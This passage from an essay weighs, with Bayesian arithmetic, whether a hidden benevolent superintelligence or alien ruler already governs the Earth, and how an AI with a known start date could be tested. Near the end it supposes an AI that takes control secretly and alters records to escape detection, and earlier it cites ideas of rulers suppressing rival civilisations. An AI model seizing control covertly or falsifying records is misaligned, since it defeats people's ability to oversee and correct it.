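If a guardian always stepped in, the chance of avoiding nuclear war was 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.9 in the guardian's favour. Someone whose belief in a benevolent ruler had fallen to 1.1 per cent because of the world's evil could raise it to about 3.1 per cent, if every ruler that otherwise held back would make an exception for nuclear war.

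The result depends heavily on how dangerous the crises were. With a 5 per cent chance of war in each, the ratio is 1.7, and with 30 per cent it is about 35. Nobody knows the right figure, and a defender who picked a high one would have to show that luck and frightened politicians were not enough to prevent war. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, partly because it showed so few of them, which was a sensible inference he could make without a guardian's help.

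We also have to allow for survivorship, since any catastrophe in our past must have been one that still allowed us to exist. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes this effect for asteroids. The one that struck about 65 million years ago was between 10 and 20 kilometres across and changed the course of evolution. A large enough asteroid would have prevented humans from ever appearing, so we could not find such an impact in our past, however often asteroids that large strike planets like ours.

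Suppose that observers would survive nine nuclear wars in ten, and treat any history with a war in it as having just one. Among the unguarded histories that still contain observers, the share with no war is

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9) ≈ 0.37

The ratio falls slightly, to about 2.7. If observers would survive only one war in ten, it falls to 1.2, and if nobody would survive, it is exactly 1. With this correction, avoiding a war that would have killed everyone is no evidence of a guardian. Philosophers dispute the correction. Some accept the Self-Indication Assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. It restores the ratio of 2.9, because a guardian would have kept everyone alive.

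The two world wars, which killed more than 70 million people, are evidence against a guardian. One that could defuse ten nuclear crises could presumably have intervened in the summer of 1914. It might have held back because it acts only when civilisation itself is at stake, but some guardians would surely have been less strict. If more than about 65 per cent of the guardians willing to prevent a nuclear war would also have prevented the world wars, the ratio for the whole record falls below 1, and the past century as a whole is evidence against a guardian.

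Even a convincing run of narrow escapes wouldn't show that the guardian was kind, because it could be protecting us for its own reasons. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Magnus Vinding (2023) suggests that aliens who came here only to gather information might occasionally prevent our self-destruction, because they would learn more from a civilisation that survived. He mentions reports by missile launch officers that UFOs had interfered with nuclear weapons, but leaves it to others to investigate them.

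### A limit on how bad things get

If the ruler prevents only harms above a certain severity, as the night-watchman AI would with invasions and genocides, then those harms should be missing from history while smaller ones occur at their natural rate. Without a ruler, there is no reason for wars, plagues and volcanic eruptions to have the same maximum severity, since their causes are so different.

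With enough data, a line like this would be easy to see. Suppose historians had good records of 90 independent disasters that each killed at least a million people, and that disasters ten times as deadly were a third as common. We would expect 30 of the 90 to have killed at least ten million people and 10 to have killed at least a hundred million. If none had killed a hundred million, the chance of that happening by luck would be about 1 in 22,000. Historians would then look for an ordinary limit, such as the number of people within reach of a disaster, but they would have trouble finding one that applied equally to wars and epidemics.

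The historical record shows no upper limit on the size of disasters at any level a benevolent ruler would be likely to choose. The Black Death killed roughly a third or more of Europe's people, so any limit would have to be above that, and above the Second World War. The higher the limit, the closer it is to human extinction, where we could not detect it, because we would have seen no extinction of our species whether or not anything was preventing it.

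A ruler might instead limit how much any one creature can suffer. Pain would then stop getting worse at some tolerable level, in people and fawns alike, and doctors would have discovered that level long ago. Fainting limits pain for some people, but many patients with terrible burns stay conscious.

### The sky

A superintelligence that arrived from elsewhere presumably controls other places too, so astronomers might see what it has done there. Radio searches since 1960 have found no beacon. *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (William Lane, 2025) reports that surveys of many galaxies have found no civilisation that uses most of the energy of a star or a galaxy, although astronomers have picked out seven stars that may have energy-collecting structures around them.

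The sky would look as it does now if nobody else were there, but it could also look this way if a superintelligence ruled our region and either had little use for stars or preferred to stay out of sight. The best-known version of the second idea is Ball's 1973 zoo hypothesis, which holds that aliens know about the Earth and have set it aside as a kind of preserve.

*Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) describes several variants. In the strictest, no alien may enter. In others, a few alien scientists study us discreetly, occasionally dabble in our affairs, or treat the whole planet as a laboratory experiment. These aliens want knowledge, and none of the variants requires them to wish us well. The wardens of a real nature reserve may love animals, but they let lions eat gazelles because they are protecting the population, not each gazelle. A superintelligence with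 the same attitude to people would leave the world much as it is, but it's doubtful whether the people it left to suffer would consider it benevolent.

*Why SETI Will Fail* (2019) argues that alien visitors would have come long before there were any people and settled in the most obvious places, since they had no reason to hide from dinosaurs, trees or fish. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) points out that any nearby civilisation with space telescopes would have found the Earth interesting long before humans appeared. These are good objections to the idea that aliens who behave like settlers are hiding from us. A superintelligence might never have built anything here, or might have removed what it had built when it saw apes making tools, but anyone defending the hypothesis then has to add one of these assumptions to it.

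Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objects that the zoo hypothesis needs every civilisation to share the motive for leaving us alone, since a single one that disagreed could give the secret away. He concludes that one early civilisation would have to dominate all the others, which he considers improbable. Darklight's Alpha Omega would satisfy this condition because Darklight has already assumed that it is dominant, so Forgan's doubt applies to that assumption.

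Vinding, who takes hidden aliens seriously, shows how to account for their hiding. He starts with a probability of 1 per cent that advanced aliens are present around the Earth, made up of a 10 per cent chance that some civilisation could have reached us by now and a 10 per cent chance that it would keep a presence here if it could. If they are here, he gives a 60 per cent chance that they would be clearly visible, 30 per cent that we would see them occasionally, and 10 per cent that they would leave no trace. He also supposes a 98 per cent chance of seeing no truly unusual craft if there are no aliens. If we have seen none, Bayes' rule gives

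(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001

The probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Vinding stresses that his figures are rough, and he suspects that people have seen some very unusual craft. He puts the chance of such sightings without aliens at 1.5 per cent, which would raise the probability to about 17 per cent. But we only know for certain that people have reported such craft, and people make baffling reports about many things. If the chance of such reports without aliens were 50 per cent, and his other figures stayed the same, the probability would fall to 0.6 per cent.

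His aliens hide because they want to study how life and civilisation develop, and too much interference would spoil the study. This is a better reason for silence than most that people have suggested for a benevolent ruler, and it also explains why the aliens don't cure our diseases. So the lack of contact and the suffering on Earth are less surprising if a hidden ruler wants to study us than if it wants to help us.

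Lane's aliens are more alarming. He reasons that almost any rational agent would want to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. He concludes that an advanced civilisation would secretly gather information about inhabited planets and eliminate potential rivals before they became an imminent danger. Vinding has also defended the hypothesis that silent rulers spread through space and allow new life to evolve, but prevent any new civilisation from becoming powerful enough to compete with them.

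Both ideas predict that something will eventually stop us. If every attempt to build a superintelligence, or to send self-copying machines to other stars, failed and engineers could not explain why, that would be good evidence of a ruler guarding its position, but poor evidence of a benevolent ruler unless that ruler also stopped wars and epidemics, or stopped only the dangerous machines.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that a ruler might want the opposite. His "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate in the whole of existence. It could consist of simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there would be one if we live in a simulation, if the universe is infinite, or if there are many universes. He argues that the host may want us to build a superintelligence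 that would respect the norms the host's members share, and may dislike delays that make it likely we never build one.

Most of those routes to a host don't put it in control of the Earth. An infinite universe would contain many superintelligences too far away to ever reach us, and Bostrom says that the host may have no direct control over some regions. A simulator could reach us, but he says it might need to stay out of the simulation for the sake of its purpose. He compares this with parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could ensure it with an injection, but refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. That respect presumably wouldn't stop them from treating the child for meningitis.

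If people build a superintelligence and nothing interferes, that will be evidence against the rulers that Vinding and Lane describe. It will provide little evidence for Bostrom's host, because we would expect the same thing if no one were watching.

### A ruler that announces itself

The most direct test is to ask. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) discusses ways of inviting any watchers to reply, including an earlier website that encouraged aliens to get in touch, for example by e-mail. The paper describes it as highly dubious that aliens could use our internet, but a superintelligence able to redirect most large events on Earth could surely send an e-mail.

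A superintelligent ruler would have to prove that it wasn't a hoaxer, but it could do so easily. It could announce that every malaria parasite would die on the first of May, and then kill them. Suppose such a message had a one in a million chance of coming true without a ruler, and a ruler was certain to send it and keep its word. Someone who had thought there was a 1.1 per cent chance of a ruler would then be more than 99.9 per cent sure of one. A ruler with bad intentions might do the same to win our trust, though this would still save people from dying of malaria.

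So far nobody has received such a message. If one benevolent ruler in four would have answered an invitation by now, the silence reduces the odds that a benevolent ruler exists by a quarter. Sending a thousand more invitations would not reduce the odds much further, because a ruler that ignored the first would probably ignore the rest.

To explain the silence, Darklight suggests that somebody might try to assassinate God with nuclear weapons if he visited us in an undeniable physical form. That threat would hardly worry a ruler as strong as Alpha Omega, which could also send the e-mail without visiting in person.

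### The price of hiding

A mind that knows what we are looking for, and is clever enough to hide, can make any of these tests give the result we would see if it didn't exist. It can let one crisis in twenty go badly, answer no messages and leave the stars unaltered. The likelihood ratio for a perfectly hidden ruler is 1, so no result could count against it. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) makes a similar distinction for the zoo hypothesis. We could find an alien probe by searching if aliens haven't tried to conceal their probes. If they are hiding deliberately, the paper treats the hypothesis as untestable and sets it aside, while allowing that it could be true.

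But adding perfect hiding to the hypothesis makes it less probable, just as adding reasons to hold back did:

P(benevolent and hidden) = P(benevolent) × P(hidden, if benevolent)

The second factor is the probability that such a being would hide if it existed. Vinding includes this factor when he gives only a 10 per cent chance that aliens would leave no trace. A defender might give a benevolent ruler a 10 per cent chance of existing, then say after each failed test that the ruler must be hidden. That defender keeps the estimate at 10 per cent without lowering it to account for the chance that such a ruler would not hide.

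A reader of *Anthropics and a cosmic immune system*, a post about huge life forms that supposedly crush any civilisation that tries to engineer the stars, used a murder case to illustrate the problem with rescuing a theory by adding assumptions. The suspect, Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, turns out to have an alibi, so someone proposes that he can teleport. Teleportation would explain how he did it, but anyone who adds that assumption should become less confident that he is guilty. Someone who argues that a benevolent superintelligence already rules the world doesn't need a separate assumption for each observation, however. A strict policy of non-interference would explain why it lets wars happen, ignores e-mails and leaves no machines lying around, though such a policy may still be improbable.

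A hidden superintelligence would be more plausible if it had a good reason to hide. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post about a civilisation spreading through space, finds permanent hiding hard to justify but temporary hiding easier. If we saw the civilisation coming, we might flee and develop weapons that could harm it, so it would do better to stay hidden until it had surrounded us. This reason applies only to a civilisation that intends to conquer us, and only until it arrives.

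One reader of that post thought that speculating about why aliens hide was about as reasonable as speculating about why angels and demons do. Another replied that the size of the universe gives us grounds for believing in aliens, and that people would once have called microorganisms imaginary too. The first reader answered that microorganisms don't try to hide from us. Germs were easy to find once people had microscopes, but a superintelligence that wanted to stay hidden would watch us develop new instruments and could avoid being detected by them.

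A benevolent superintelligence could also do some good while staying hidden from every test. If it saved one in a hundred of the young children who now die, it would save about 48,000 a year, and statisticians could not detect the difference because estimates of child deaths are much less precise than that. So we can't rule out a benevolent superintelligence that does that much good in secret. But one in control of the world could do far more, and to stay hidden it would have to value secrecy above the lives of all the children it could save only by being noticed.

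### An AI with a starting date

An AI that people built would be much easier to test. People would have records of when they built it, how they trained it, what they asked it to do and what the world was like beforehand, so researchers could compare the years before and after it took control.

Child mortality is a good measure because the records are fairly good and almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Since 1990 the death rate for children under five has fallen by a little under 3 per cent a year. Suppose an AI had gained control in 2023, when the rate was 37 per 1,000 births. If the trend continued, the rate would be about 28 ten years later. Many rich countries already have rates below 5, using ordinary clinics, clean water and vaccines, so a superintelligence that wanted children to live could aim for at least that everywhere.

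| Ten years after the AI takes control | If it leaves the world as it was | If it uses its control to help |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths under five, per 1,000 births | About 28 | Fewer than 5 |
| Polio and Guinea worm | Still being fought, or ended by the existing campaigns | Gone within a few years |
| Wars between countries | About as common as before | Rare, and most invasions fail early |
| City earthquakes | People get no more warning than before | Warnings, or safer buildings, wherever these are possible |

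People who hope for a beneficial superintelligence expect something like the right-hand column. In a 2026 opinion piece, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh asks whether the highest form of intelligence might be kind, reduce suffering and help people flourish. He expects advanced AI to solve problems that might otherwise take us centuries. He admits that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be kind, because nobody has observed such a mind. His main evidence is weak, since it is that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be kind, but he is clear about what a kind superintelligence would do.

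He also describes a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, that engineers should build "maternal instincts" into AI systems so that they care about people as a mother cares about her child. Suppose engineers did this and put the resulting AI in charge of the world, and it then let six-week-old babies die of infections as often as before. Almost everyone would expect a mother to prevent those deaths, so they would look for a bug in the AI.

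Child deaths could fall under either human or AI control, so a fall alone would not show which was in place. Rafizadeh cites OpenAI's report in September 2026 that thousands of AI agents working together had produced a formal proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Agents like these might one day design a dozen new vaccines while people still decided who received them. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know who was making the decisions. They could examine records of those decisions and check whether anyone had overruled the AI.

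An AI that took control secretly would be harder to detect, since nobody would know which two periods to compare. Researchers could look for a date when several unrelated trends changed suddenly, such as the numbers of deaths from infection, failed invasions and laboratories making unexpected discoveries. An AI clever enough to take over might also alter the records, though it would have trouble altering the printed yearbooks in every library. If it changed nothing, the trends would show no such break, and people would have to rely on evidence about the AI itself.

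They would need that evidence in any case, because the test depends on knowing that the AI is benevolent before seeing what it does with the world. If people call it benevolent only when child mortality falls, then a benevolent AI helps by definition. If they call it benevolent whatever happens, then no observation could count against the claim, as in the parable of the gardener. Researchers would have to judge its goals separately, from its training, internal workings and earlier behaviour, which together might justify a fair degree of confidence.

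Suppose the AI is in control and everything researchers can find out about its goals suggests it wants people to fare well. If deaths of children under five fall to 4 per 1,000 because of the AI's own decisions, that refutes the claim that a benevolent superintelligence would leave the world looking as it does now. If the rate is still 28 per 1,000 after ten years and nobody had forbidden the AI to help, that refutes the expectation that it would. A night-watchman AI that left medicine to people on its builders' instructions would not be evidence for either view.

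Nobody has run this test, but someone who defends the hidden-ruler view can say in advance which result to expect. Anyone who expects 28 should also expect that if the people now trying to build a benevolent superintelligence succeed, it won't save their children.
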